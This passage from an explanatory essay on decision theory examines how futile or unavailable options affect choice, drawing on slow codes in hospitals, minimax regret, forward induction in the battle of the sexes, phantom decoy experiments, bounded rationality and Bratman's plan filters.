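A failed attempt is also easy to mistake for a futile one. In 2003, 1.5 million people marched in London against the invasion of Iraq, and Britain joined the war anyway. Jonathan Parry thinks the march was still valuable. LSE's *What's the Point of Protest* (2023), a reply to Parry, agrees but disputes his explanation. But many marchers presumably hoped to stop the war. For them s was above zero, so the march could have been worth joining even without side effects.

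### Resuscitation for the family's sake

Hospital staff sometimes make a futile attempt out of loyalty, or so that relatives can feel they were loyal. In a "slow code", staff resuscitate a patient more slowly or less intensively than usual because they think resuscitation won't work. *Public preferences regarding slow codes in critical care* cites a survey of American medical professionals in which about two-thirds had cared for a patient who received a slow code. When treatment was futile, 52% thought a slow code was ethical, 28% favoured a full attempt and 19% favoured none.

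Staff can also make a real but short attempt. A physician quoted in *The Influence of Hospital Policies on Clinicians' Decisions to Withhold or Withdraw* would rather do this than leave relatives feeling guilty for not advocating for the patient.

Critics say that slow codes are dishonest and cause the patient needless pain. *Slow Codes are symptomatic of ethically and legally inappropriate CPR policies* notes that doctors generally have no ethical obligation to give futile treatment, and that some writers think doctors are obliged to withhold it. Any harm from the attempt falls on the patient, while the relatives receive the benefit, so whether the formula favors the attempt depends on whose interests the doctor counts. The formula can't determine whose interests should count, because it takes the utilities as given.

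The dishonesty of a slow code also matters to the calculation. A slow code comforts relatives only if they believe the staff did all they could, and they may be angry if they find out otherwise. A short attempt that the staff have openly explained doesn't carry that risk.

### Promises to try

A promise to try often lapses once it is clear that trying is pointless, so even if the patient has promised to try to raise her arm, that promise may not give her enough reason to strain. In *Promising to Try*, D'Cruz and Kalef (2015) describe someone with an unreliable car who is asked to meet a friend at the station. He should promise only to try, which warns the friend to have another plan. If an earthquake then destroys the highway, nobody expects him to come or even to try.

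Pruss (2020) gives a further reason to doubt that such promises are about trying for its own sake. Someone who has promised to try to email a paper tonight presses "send", and the software reports a temporary fault that has now cleared and offers to send the message. He clicks "No", reasoning that he has already tried and so has kept his promise. Pruss finds this vicious, and suggests that a promise to try to do something gives a person a reason to do it, but requires an apology only if he doesn't make a reasonable effort. On that view, a promise to try to raise an arm gives the patient a reason to raise it, and she can't act on that reason while the strap holds. A reasonable effort probably doesn't include one that she knows is useless.

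The promise matters more when the other person wants the attempt itself. D'Cruz and Kalef allow for exceptional cases in which someone relies on a result of trying. If the patient promised to pull against the strap so that the nurse could test it, the patient can't excuse not pulling by saying that the strap would have held.

A duty to try in international law has a similar limit. In its 2007 judgment on the genocide at Srebrenica, the ICJ, the United Nations' main court, described the duty to prevent genocide as one of conduct, not result. A state breaches it by manifestly failing to take measures within its power that might have contributed to prevention. A state can't excuse itself merely by showing that it would not have succeeded alone, but the duty doesn't seem to cover measures that could not have contributed at all. The court doubted the Yugoslav authorities' claim that they had been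 powerless, because they were known to have influence over the Bosnian Serbs.

### Benefits that come from deciding

Some side effects that people attribute to an attempt occur before it starts. In Pollock's Congress example, suppose his wife's anger at the decision is worth −3 and her excitement once he is running is worth 5 (again, the numbers are not his). Pollock observes that people often decide to do things, such as going to the grocery store, and never get round to them. If he has a 0.8 chance of following through, deciding to run is worth −3 + 0.8 × 5 = 1. Once he has decided and his wife has been angry, running is worth 5, because backing out would not undo the anger.

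The strapped patient should likewise separate the benefits of deciding to strain from the benefits of straining. Suppose there is no sensor, but at noon she could end an hour's fretting by deciding to strain at one o'clock, and the relief would be worth 2. If she counts that relief as a benefit of straining, then straining appears to be worth 2 − 1 = 1, which is better than lying still. But by one o'clock she has already had the relief, and straining will bring her only pain. If she can foresee this at noon, she may not be able to make the decision, as in the toxin puzzle. A sensor in the strap would be different because it responds only when she pulls, so its benefit would come from the attempt itself.

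### When it is safe to drop an option

An agent can safely drop an option if some remaining option is at least as good once she has counted every effect. If A is the option she is thinking of dropping and B is the best of those that would remain, dropping A costs her:

Loss = EU(A) − EU(B), or 0 if B is at least as good as A

The test follows from the rule that an agent should choose an option that no alternative beats. If B is at least as good as A, the agent can do as well without A. With the sensor at p = 0.5, the patient can drop the attempt because lighting the lamp is equally good. At p = 0.7 she can't drop the attempt, but she could drop the lamp, even though she would succeed in lighting it.

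When she drops several options at once, she has to compare each one with the options that remain. Suppose a steady pull and a sharp tug would both set off the sensor, and each is worth 6. She can safely drop either one if she keeps the other. If she drops both because each is as good as the other, she is left with the lamp and loses 2.

She doesn't always need an exact score. If a visit from the nurse were worth only 5, straining would score 5 − 1 = 4 even with a perfect sensor, so she could drop it without estimating p. When the visit is worth 10, straining could score as much as 9, so she has to consider how reliable the sensor is.

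Her estimates may be wrong, including her certainty that the strap will hold. The test also depends on the other options' scores staying the same when one option is removed.

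## Can listing an option that is never chosen change the choice among the others?

Whether an agent can safely drop an option depends on whether the remaining options keep their scores. They do if the agent maximises expected utility, because the formula scores each option separately.

Adding an option F to the list can therefore have only two results. If F scores higher than every other option, the agent takes F. Otherwise, whatever was best before is still best, though F may tie with it. Even the misleading entry "raise the right arm" changes the strapped patient's choice only by scoring highest, not by making the lamp look worse than lying still.

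This argument leaves out the time it takes to evaluate an extra option. It also assumes that the list doesn't affect the agent's credences or utilities, and that she chooses whatever has the highest expected utility.

### What a list can reveal

Economists often state this kind of independence as a condition on choices. Amartya Sen's "property alpha" requires that an option chosen from a list still be chosen when other options are removed. His "property beta" requires that if two options are both acceptable choices from a list, adding more options must leave both acceptable or neither. An agent who maximises expected utility satisfies both properties. A patient would violate property alpha if she lit the lamp when her only alternative was lying still, but chose to lie still once someone had mentioned the bell.

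That wouldn't necessarily make her irrational. Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. In one of his examples, a man would accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea rather than go home, but he goes home if the acquaintance offers him a choice of tea or cocaine. He would never have taken the cocaine, but the offer changes his opinion of his host. Luce and Raiffa described a similar case in 1957, in which a diner orders salmon in an unfamiliar restaurant, then changes to steak when he hears that the kitchen also serves frog's legs, which he takes as a sign of a good chef.

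In both cases the extra item changes somebody's credences. Sen also describes a case in which it changes the outcome of choosing an option. A polite guest takes an apple when there are two in the basket but leaves it when it is the last one. "Taking an apple" and "taking the last apple" are different outcomes for him, so he could maximise expected utility in both situations.

Listing a futile option can also change the choice by giving the agent evidence about the other options. Suppose the patient could also shout, which is worth 2, and that the lamp's value of 4 again comes from a 50% chance of a visit worth 8. A printed card by the bed lists the ways to call for help, including ringing the bell with the right arm. Since patients in that bed always wear the strap, she infers that whoever wrote the card never checked it, and that perhaps nobody watches the lamp either. If her credence that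 the lamp will bring a visit falls to 0.2, the lamp is worth only 1.6 and she should shout.

She wouldn't have learned anything by writing the bell on a list of her own, because she already knew whatever led her to write it. Crossing the bell off the card wouldn't restore her confidence in the lamp either. The card matters because of who wrote it, and she should consider that before she compares her options.

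### Regret over something unattainable

Some decision rules do compare each option with the rest of the list. One of them, minimax regret, is for an agent who has no idea how likely the various states are. In each state, an option's regret is the best payoff on the list in that state minus the option's own payoff. The agent finds each option's greatest regret and chooses the option for which it is smallest. (The usual version assumes that she later learns the true state. Bonanno, in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, extends the rule to agents who may not, for instance because they see only the outcome.)

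Suppose there are two states. Option A yields 8 in the first and 0 in the second, while option B yields 2 and 5. An agent who picks A misses out on nothing in the first state and 5 in the second. If she picks B, she misses out on 6 in the first state and nothing in the second. She chooses A because its greatest regret is smaller. Now suppose she also has option F, which yields 0 in the first state and 12 in the second.

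| Option | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Greatest regret without F | Greatest regret with F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| F | 0 | 12 | not on the list | 8 |

With F on the list, the agent chooses B. She doesn't choose F, but adding F reverses the order of A and B because it raises the best payoff in the second state from 5 to 12.

A defender of the rule can say that missing out on 12 is a reason for regret, but only if F is genuinely available. If F is futile and the 12 comes from describing it as a success, the agent is certain that nothing she could have done would have earned 12. Describing F as an attempt corrects the mistake. If trying and failing has a payoff of −1 in either state, the best payoffs are 8 and 5 again, and she goes back to A.

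Regret is measured from the best payoff in each state, so a new option changes the regrets of the others only if it beats all of them in at least one state. If some existing option does at least as well in every state, the new option can't change the others' regrets. Its own regret is also never lower than that existing option's, so the agent has no reason to prefer it. The painful attempt against the strap is such an option, because lying still is better in every state.

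The reversal occurs because minimax regret counts only each option's worst state. F adds 7 to the regret of both A and B in the second state. That was already A's worst state, so A's score rises by the full 7. B's worst state was the first, so its score rises by only 1. Minimising average regret would not produce a reversal. If the agent gives each state a credence of 0.5, the averages without F are 2.5 for A and 3 for B. F adds 3.5 to both, so A stays ahead. Minimising average regret always gives the same ranking as maximising expected utility, because the best payoff in each state is the same whichever option is assessed, so it cancels out.

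A rule that switches between two standards can also make a choice depend on an option that is never chosen. Suppose a woman chooses the most generous option unless it would leave her with less than 5, in which case she chooses whatever leaves her with the most money. If she can either keep all her money, which leaves her with 10, or make a small gift, which leaves her with 8, she makes the gift. If "give everything away" is added, the most generous option would leave her with nothing, so she keeps all her money. She does this even if she is certain that her bank would block the transfer, as long as the list describes the donation as a success.

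### Duplicates and random choice

People sometimes make mistakes when comparing options, and economists often model this by giving better options a higher probability instead of having the agent always choose the best one. In a common version, the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its utility:

P(A) = exp(U(A)) / Σ exp(U(X))

The sum runs over every option X on the list. Suppose pulling a lever is worth 1 and doing nothing is worth 0. Since exp(1) is about 2.72 and exp(0) is 1, the agent pulls the lever with probability 2.72/3.72, or 73%.

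If we add three futile options that carry no penalty, such as pressing a button painted on the wall, each has a utility of 0, like doing nothing, and so adds 1 to the sum. The probability of pulling the lever falls to 2.72/6.72, or 40%.

| Futile options added | Chance of pulling the lever if each is worth 0 | Chance of pulling the lever if each is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 58% | 67% |
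| 3 | 40% | 56% |
| 10 | 20% | 37% |

The agent does sometimes choose the futile options here, so each one makes it less likely to pull the lever. The lever is still about 2.7 times as likely as doing nothing, however many painted buttons there are, because the formula preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two options. Painful futile options reduce the chance of a good choice less than harmless ones do, because the agent chooses them less often.

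In the best-known objection to the formula, a commuter is equally likely to drive or take the red bus. If the bus company adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour, the formula gives each of the three alternatives a probability of one third. The probability of driving therefore falls from one half to one third, although the second colour of bus gives the commuter no reason to drive less.

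One remedy is to group the duplicates. The agent first chooses between pulling the lever and everything that amounts to doing nothing, then chooses within the group. If the whole group counts as a single option worth 0, the lever's probability returns to 73%. But this works only if someone has noticed that the painted button does nothing. Making mistakes much rarer also helps. If we multiply all the utilities by 5 before applying the formula, three duplicates reduce the lever's probability only from 99.3% to 97.4%.

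### Money that nobody burns

An option can also influence a choice because other people know about it. Suppose two friends, Anna and Ben, want to go to a concert together but must each choose between Bach and Stravinsky without consulting the other. Meeting at Bach is worth 3 to Anna and 1 to Ben, meeting at Stravinsky is worth 1 to Anna and 3 to Ben, and missing each other is worth 0 to both. Game theorists call this the battle of the sexes. Meeting at either concert is stable, since neither friend would gain by going to the other one alone, and the payoffs favour neither concert overall.

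In a variant of the game, Anna can burn one unit of money in front of Ben before they choose, which does nothing except make her poorer. Van Damme, in *Stable Equilibria and Forward Induction*, and Ben-Porath and Dekel (1992), in *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice*, independently introduced examples of this kind. Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), in *Iterated Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies*, work through the version with these payoffs.

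A plan for Anna specifies whether she burns the money and where she goes. A plan for Ben specifies where he goes if she burns it and where he goes if she doesn't. Anna's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Anna's plan | Ben: Bach in any case | Ben: Bach unless she burns | Ben: Stravinsky unless she burns | Ben: Stravinsky in any case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the money, Bach | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
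| Keep the money, Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Burn it, Bach | 2, 1 | −1, 0 | 2, 1 | −1, 0 |
| Burn it, Stravinsky | −1, 0 | 0, 3 | −1, 0 | 0, 3 |

A plan is weakly dominated if another plan does at least as well whatever the other player does, and better in at least one case. The argument removes such plans one after another:

1. "Burn it, Stravinsky" never pays Anna more than "keep the money, Bach", and it pays less in three of the four columns. She drops it.
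2. If Anna burns the money, Ben can now infer that she is going to Bach. He drops both plans that would send him to Stravinsky after a burning.
3. Burning the money and going to Bach is now sure to pay Anna 2. Keeping it and going to Stravinsky pays at most 1, so she drops that plan.
4. Anna is now going to Bach even if she keeps her money. Ben therefore drops "Stravinsky unless she burns", which leaves him going to Bach in any case.
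5. Anna gets 3 by keeping the money and 2 by burning it, so she keeps it.

Both players go to Bach, and neither burns anything. Without the option of burning, the argument couldn't start, because neither concert is a dominated choice in the original game. Forward induction means inferring what a player will do from what she has already given up or declined to give up.

Anna would succeed if she tried to burn money, so that option isn't futile. But a futile attempt could serve the same purpose if it involved a visible loss. The strapped patient loses 1 by straining, and a nurse can see her do it. If she and the nurse had to coordinate under payoffs like these, her ability to strain would work like Anna's ability to burn a unit, even if both were certain that the strap would hold. Successfully raising the arm couldn't play this role, because the nurse knows that she will never see it and so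 doesn't need to interpret it.

Ben-Porath and Dekel prove a general result for two-player games in which one player has a single favourite outcome and the other would lose by changing only his own part in it. If the first player can burn any multiple of a small enough unit of money, eliminating weakly dominated plans gives her that outcome with nothing burned. In one of their examples, giving her the option to burn a single fixed amount doesn't work, but letting her choose from a range of amounts does. The two players both get 90 or both get 72 if they coordinate, and 0 if they don't. By choosing at random in the right proportions, the first player can guarantee an average of 40. Burning 32 or more would therefore show that she wasn't aiming for the 72, but it would leave her with at most 58 even if she got the 90. That isn't enough to rule out keeping the money and aiming for the 72.

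### Should Ben be convinced?

Ben may be able to answer Anna's signal with one of his own. Ben-Porath and Dekel find that if both players can burn money in turn, whoever burns last has the advantage. If they burn simultaneously, the argument may fail to select an outcome even when both want the same one. An opponent's reply can also undo a signal that consists of giving something up. In a game that Ben-Porath and Dekel take from Kohlberg and Mertens, a player turns down a sure payoff of 2 to show that she is aiming for 5. If her opponent can burn 2 in reply, the elimination argument leads to her taking the sure payoff instead.

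If the argument is correct, it is also unclear what Ben should infer from seeing Anna burn money. She should expect 3 if she keeps her money, so burning any would be a mistake. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that Ben could just as well conclude that she is irrational as that she is going to Bach. Anna's confidence that she will get 3 depends on how Ben would interpret a burning, so this doubt undermines the argument even when she burns nothing.

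Osborne and Rubinstein also doubt that the option to burn a dollar belongs in the game, since no reasonable person choosing between concerts would think it relevant. Players simplify a situation before they analyse it, and Osborne and Rubinstein would expect them to leave out the burning even if a referee explained it to them. This follows Rubinstein's view in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* (1991) that a game should describe the relevant factors as the players perceive them. It is a reason to leave out an option even when anyone could take it, but Osborne and Rubinstein admit that they have no clear principle for deciding which options are irrelevant.

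The elimination procedure also has a technical weakness, because which plans survive can depend on the order in which they are removed. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) credits this point to Marx and Swinkels. Ben-Porath and Dekel partly guard against the problem by requiring a player who drops any weakly dominated plan to drop all of their weakly dominated plans at once.

Experimenters have found little support for burning money, but more for giving up a sure payoff. Evdokimov and Rustichini (2016) asked players to explain their reasoning in a battle of the sexes in which one player could first choose an outside option. Players who moved first often understood what their choice could signal, but weren't confident that the other player would understand it. That would be a particular problem for Anna, whose plan depends on Ben following several more steps.

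### Phantom alternatives

The experiments that come closest to listing a futile option are about shopping. They use phantom alternatives, which people can see and compare with the other options but can't have, such as a sold-out hotel room. Suppose room T scores 8 for comfort and 4 for price, and room C scores 4 for comfort and 8 for price, where a higher price score means a cheaper room. A third room, P, scores 9 for comfort and 4 for price. P is more comfortable than T at the same price, but C is cheaper than P. Since P is sold out, it should make no difference to anyone choosing between T and C.

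*The Phantom Decoy Effect in Perceptual Decision Making* reports that people often choose T more when they have seen P. Property alpha prohibits this pattern, because an unavailable option changes the choice between two available ones.

Psychologists have proposed several explanations. People may take P as their reference point, so that T seems a small loss on comfort and C a large one. They may want the closest substitute for what they can't have. Or P may widen the range of scores and so change how much weight people give to comfort and price. These explanations differ in which phantoms should help T, so experimenters tested them by varying the phantom's position. They gave participants sets of three options, and half of the sets contained a phantom at one of five positions relative to the other options.

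Hedgcock, Rao and Chen studied options that disappear from a choice, and compared them to Ralph Nader's candidacy against Al Gore. Some voters considered Gore better than Nader in every respect, while others considered Nader better. The researchers therefore studied both options that were better than one of those remaining and options that were worse. Sold-out rooms are usually better than one of those remaining, because attractive rooms are the ones that sell out.

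More recent work has extended the finding to other choices and other species. Cao and Tsetsos (2022), in *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice*, treat it as established that an unavailable third option can sway a decision between two goods, typically depending on where it lies relative to them. Marini et al. (2024) found that phantoms better than the target influenced capuchin monkeys' choices, and so did decoys worse than the target, whether or not the monkeys could have those decoys. Minimax regret can't explain the whole pattern, because an unavailable decoy that is worse than the target couldn't change a choice made by that rule.

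Central bearded dragons, an Australian lizard, also respond to options they can't choose. Researchers adjusted the quantities of two foods until each lizard was indifferent between them, then added a better food that it couldn't reach. The lizards' choices between the original two shifted.

Part of the effect could be sensible for human shoppers. A sold-out room must have appealed to other guests, which may be a good sign for similar rooms. Popularity can't explain the behaviour of lizards, but animals may learn something else from the available options. The forum post *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives* describes an article in *Biology Letters* showing that apparently irrational choices by animals can resemble an optimal strategy if the presence or absence of an option carries information about the future. An animal that used this information would be responding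 to evidence, as Sen's guest does. An experiment can show that the effect is an error only if it ensures that the phantom's presence is uninformative.

A missed opportunity can also have the opposite effect. Someone who missed a half-price sale on a coat is often less willing to buy the coat at a smaller discount later. Zhang (2024) brings together research on sold-out products, which tend to help a similar product, and research on missed discounts, which tend to hurt it, even though the unavailable option is close to the one still on sale in both cases. Zhang's experiment compares the two directly, using four phantoms superior to the target, four missed discounts, and several other unavailable options, including one identical to the target. It also measures whether people buy anything, since a phantom could make T more attractive than C while making both less attractive than buying nothing.

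The effect of an unavailable option also depends on when people learn that it is unavailable. Whitfield, in a master's thesis, cites findings that a phantom can increase a brand's share if shoppers know in advance that they can't have it, but can make them switch brands if they find out only after choosing it. A patient who responded like these shoppers might choose differently depending on whether she noticed the strap before or after settling on the bell. She also couldn't rely on removing the bell's influence by crossing it off her list after considering it, because shoppers who know from the start that a product is unavailable are still influenced by seeing it.

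## Why must a realistic agent leave most options out, and how do people do it?

An agent that can take any of 10 actions at each of 12 steps has 10¹², or a trillion, possible action sequences. A computer that scored a million sequences a second would need about eleven and a half days to score them all, and each extra step would multiply that time by ten. *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) points out that a chess player has thirty-odd moves to choose from, and the opponent has about as many replies to each. It adds that planning a route or preparing a meal poses the same basic problem.

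If some of the ten actions are futile at every step, dropping them cuts the number of sequences by a much larger proportion than it cuts the number of actions.

| Actions left at each step | Sequences of 12 actions |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 trillion |
| 9 | 282 billion |
| 5 | 244 million |
| 2 | 4,096 |

A single deletion saves the most at the first step, where it removes the 100 billion sequences that begin with the deleted action.

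### The price of thinking

Pruning helps an agent only if thinking uses up time, energy or money. Otherwise, the agent could score all trillion sequences and take the best one, and pruning would either leave that sequence in place or remove it. In *Harmful Options*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky notes that an agent with limited computing power can do worse when it has more options, because it spends some of that power on evaluating them. If the winning move were the only legal one, an unbeatable chess program would need only one line of code.

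In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon made such limits central to the study of choice. His term "bounded rationality" refers to the rationality of agents with limited time, knowledge and computing ability. One procedure that suits them is satisficing, which means looking at options one at a time and taking the first that is good enough. Suppose the strapped patient will settle for anything worth at least 3. If lighting the lamp is the first thing she thinks of, she lights it, because it is worth 4. She never finds out whether her strap contains a sensor that would make straining worth 9.

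In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a rational agent should maximise expected utility after allowing for the resources that thinking uses. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes a more recent version of this idea, resource-rational analysis, which includes the use of those resources in the agent's utility function. Behaviour that looks like a mistake may then be a sensible use of limited resources.

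Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, two computer scientists, applied the idea to individual steps of reasoning. For a single step, the value of a computation is:

VOC = (expected value of the choice made after the computation) − (value of the best choice without it) − (cost of the computation)

*Learning to select computations* (2017) states their full definition, which also allows for further thinking afterwards and subtracts a penalty for that too. The agent stops thinking and acts when no computation has a positive value.

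Suppose the patient has a credence of 0.4 that her strap contains a perfect sensor. Straining is worth 9 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × (−1) = 3. Lighting the lamp is worth 4, so without further thought she would light it. But if she thinks back over what the nurse told her, she can work out whether there is a sensor. She would then strain if there is one and light the lamp if there isn't, which has an expected utility of 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 4 = 6. This is 2 more than lighting the lamp without thinking back, so remembering is worthwhile if the effort lowers her utility by less than 2.

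Suppose she knows that there is no sensor. She could still wonder whether straining would be worth −1 or −3, but she would light the lamp in either case, so wondering takes effort and gains her nothing. The same is true of wondering exactly how much it would hurt to pull out the drip, although she would succeed if she tried. Further thought about an option is wasted when it can't change the choice, whether because the option would fail or for some other reason.

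### When a futility check pays

Before evaluating an option in full, an agent can run a cheaper check on whether it is futile. Suppose evaluating an option costs e, checking it costs t, and a fraction f of the options are futile. Evaluating all N options costs N × e. An agent that checks first pays for N checks, then evaluates only the fraction 1 − f that pass:

Cost with checking = N × t + N × (1 − f) × e

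Subtracting this from N × e gives the effort saved:

Saving = N × (f × e − t)

Checking first therefore saves effort when t is less than f × e. If e = 100, t = 5 and f = 0.9, checking takes 5 units of effort per option, and evaluating the options that pass adds an average of 0.1 × 100 = 10, for a total of 15 instead of 100.

| Fraction of options that are futile | Cost per option with checking | Cost per option without checking |
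|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 15 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 6 | 100 |

A check can save effort without catching every futile option. If it catches only half of them, then 55% of all options go on to a full evaluation when f = 0.9, and the average effort per option is 5 + 0.55 × 100 = 60. In general, a check that catches a fraction r of the futile options saves effort when t is less than r × f × e.

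Futile options also often take less effort to evaluate than the others, contrary to the test's assumption, because an agent may notice that an action can't succeed as soon as it starts to work out the consequences. If noticing this takes 4 units of effort, evaluating everything takes an average of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 4 = 13.6 units per option, and using a separate check that takes 5 units per option raises the average to 15.

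The calculation includes only effort and assumes that the agent would have rejected every deleted option anyway. A futile option can have useful side effects, so a safe check would also have to look for those, which would raise t.

### The regress

Even at 15 units each, a trillion sequences would take 15 trillion units, including 5 trillion for the checks alone. Checking each action as a plan grows takes far fewer units than checking finished sequences, but with five usable actions at each step, there would still be 244 million sequences to evaluate. An agent in this position can't consider every option and then discard most of them, so it must leave most of them out from the start.

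Good's advice about the effort that thinking takes doesn't solve the problem, because working out whether a thought is worth having also takes thought. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that Russell and Wefald recognised this. Finding the best sequence of computations would take an impractical amount of computing. A common compromise is to compare the possible next computations only by their immediate benefits. Nicholas Hay and others found that programs using this short-sighted rule planned better than programs that didn't reason about their computations.

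At some point the agent has to rely on something it doesn't evaluate, such as a habit or an existing plan. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, quotes Bratman's view that a person who sticks to an intention without reflecting on it is rational if she does so from a general habit that is reasonable for her to have. She can judge the habit by its usual consequences and doesn't need to work out each time whether to follow it.

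### Plans as filters

Bratman's theory of intention, which requires a person's plans to be consistent with her beliefs, also explains how she can ignore most of what she could do. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned the theory into a design for an artificial agent. Someone who has decided to read a certain book today has to get hold of it, so she thinks about the library and the bookshop. Her plan gives her a problem to solve and excludes whatever would conflict with it, so she doesn't need to compare everything else she could do with her day.

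In their design, one component proposes ways of carrying out existing plans, and another proposes new options when the agent notices a change in its surroundings. A filter then blocks any proposals that are inconsistent with the agent's plans and beliefs, and the agent weighs only the remaining ones against one another. The plans leave many details open. For example, a plan to buy a book conflicts with a plan to spend all one's cash at lunch only if it includes paying for the book in cash.

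The filter blocks "raise my right arm" but allows "try to raise my right arm", unless the patient has planned something else for the same moment. It also blocks some options that would succeed, such as phoning her sister at one o'clock if she has arranged to see a physiotherapist then.

The filter must take much less computation than deliberation, or there would be no reason to have it. Bratman and colleagues suggest, for instance, that it could check only whether two actions overlap in time or place. They accept that such a simple filter will make mistakes. It may be "leaky" and let through options that conflict with the plan, or "clogged" and block some that don't.

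The most serious objection is that a filter can exclude the best option even when it works as designed. Cariani imagines someone who has booked a trip to New York to see a musical when a favourite artist announces a concert near Washington. The concert conflicts with the trip, so a strict filter would exclude it, even if the person would much prefer the concert.

Bratman and colleagues therefore add an override, which sends some conflicting options to deliberation anyway. They illustrate it with Rosie, a computer-repair robot on its way to replace the display tube of a faulty terminal. If Rosie finds that someone has merely turned the contrast down, it should reconsider, since adjusting the contrast is far cheaper than fitting a new tube. If it finds that the old tube is repairable, reconsidering may be a mistake even if repair is slightly better, because Rosie could replace the tube and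 move on to the next job in the time it takes to decide.

No override could always let through exactly the options worth switching to. If one did, the agent could skip deliberation and adopt whatever got through. A less sensitive override saves the agent pointless deliberation but makes it miss more opportunities.

Experimenters have studied this trade-off in Tileworld, a simulated grid in which an agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes while new holes keep appearing. As Cariani recounts, Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette had their agent reconsider its target only when a new hole was worth more than the current one by a set margin. With a margin of 15, an agent heading for a 10-point hole would ignore a 12-point hole but consider one worth 30. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared agents that reconsidered at different intervals. Agents that finished before reconsidering did better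 when the world changed slowly, and agents that reconsidered constantly did best when it changed very fast.

Cariani objects that points can be a poor guide, because an agent that wants to reach a target score as early as possible might do better to fill a small hole nearby. Comparing how desirable the two holes are overall would fix this, but that comparison is itself deliberation, so the override would save almost no effort. Cariani proposes that an agent reconsider whenever a conflicting option is good enough in a single respect that the agent can assess very easily.

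This seems a sensible way to notice opportunities, but it could also let futile options back in. If the patient's override depended only on the size of the prize, any mention of the bell would trigger it, because the bell is worth more than the lamp. She would then evaluate trying for the bell, reject it and return to the lamp. This would waste some thought each time without changing what she did, so the override would also need a quick check on whether the prize was attainable.

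### Three ways an option can be missing

The patient may leave an option out because she pruned it as futile, pruned it as poor, or never thought of it. The last isn't strictly pruning, since there was nothing to remove. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, by Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), defines generating an option as forming a mental representation of a candidate for goal-directed action. On this definition, shaking the rail beside her bed to make a loud rattle isn't yet an option for a patient who has never thought of it.

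In all three cases an observer sees only that the patient doesn't do the thing. To tell the cases apart, the observer would have to see what changes her behaviour.

| Why the option is missing | Example | What would bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned as futile | Raising the right arm | Loosening the strap |
| Pruned as poor | Pulling out the drip | A large enough reward |
| Never thought of | Shaking the bed rail | A reminder |

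### What comes to mind

Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, reviewed research across the cognitive sciences and concluded that the actions people consider by default are likely to occur and generally valuable. *What Comes to Mind?* reports two experiments on a similar idea. In one, people gave the first quantity they thought of, such as the number of hours of television a person could watch in a day. Their answers reflected a mixture of what they thought was usual and what they thought was good.

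If options come to mind in this way, people need no extra effort to leave out actions that never work. Nobody has found it useful to stare at a door to open it, so people seldom think of doing that. But they may still think of an action that usually works when it happens to be blocked. Raising her right arm has been useful to the patient all her life, so it will probably be among the first things she thinks of.

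Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value*, tested a mechanism that would have this weakness. They propose that people first use options' average past value, which they can recall almost instantly, to bring a few to mind, and then work out how good each would be in the present situation before choosing.

A simulation shows why this might be efficient. An agent has 1,000 actions to choose from and 1,025 units of time. Working out an action's present value takes 1 unit, and performing an action takes 25. If the agent evaluates every action, it can perform the best one once. If it relies on past value alone, it can act 41 times but chooses less well. When past and present value were imperfectly correlated, the agent earned the most by evaluating between 2 and 12 of the actions with the highest past value. Evaluating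 all 1,000 was never best, and choosing which actions to evaluate at random did much worse than choosing them by past value.

In the first of nine experiments, the researchers asked people to imagine they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. Participants had 30 seconds to choose something to cook for dinner. They then listed every food that had come to mind, including any they had quickly rejected, and rated how much they generally liked each one and how well it suited the situation. The table gives the results for the 185 people in the analysis.

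| Foods | Rated above the midpoint | Rated below the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Came to mind: general liking | 66% | 13% |
| Came to mind: suitability tonight | 49% | 33% |
| Finally chosen: suitability tonight | 85% | 3% |

A third of the foods that came to mind were unsuitable, but people hardly ever chose one. They seem to have rejected most of the unsuitable ones after thinking of them.

People's memories of what they had considered may be unreliable, and favourite foods differ from other foods in many ways. In later experiments, Morris and colleagues therefore used the months of the year. Participants learned a randomly assigned value for each month, from 1 to 12 points. They then had to name a month whose third letter came late in the alphabet, and the earlier points no longer counted. Months that had been worth more were still somewhat more likely to come to mind, but once a month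 had come to mind, its old value didn't detectably influence whether people chose it. The effect on which months came to mind was small, and it didn't appear in a version in which every month lost points.

Options people have valued in the past tend to come to mind even when they are looking for bad ones. The researchers asked some of 387 people which dinner they would most want someone to cook for them, and asked the others which they would least want. People looking for a bad dinner were over six times as likely to think of a food they liked as people looking for a good dinner were to think of one they disliked. Some of this difference could arise because people know more foods they like than dislike. A version with months, which avoids that problem, gave a similar but less certain result.

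Mills and Phillips (2023), in *Locating what comes to mind in empirically derived representational spaces*, argue that past value is only one of the features that guide what people think of. According to Nautilus (2023), they tested more than 2,000 people. In one scenario, participants had time to show a group of children only one animal at the zoo, and the children were afraid of large animals. Participants still thought of large, dangerous animals first, before settling on something cute. As with the forbidden foods, knowing that an option was unsuitable didn't stop people from thinking of it.

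### Stopping at a loss

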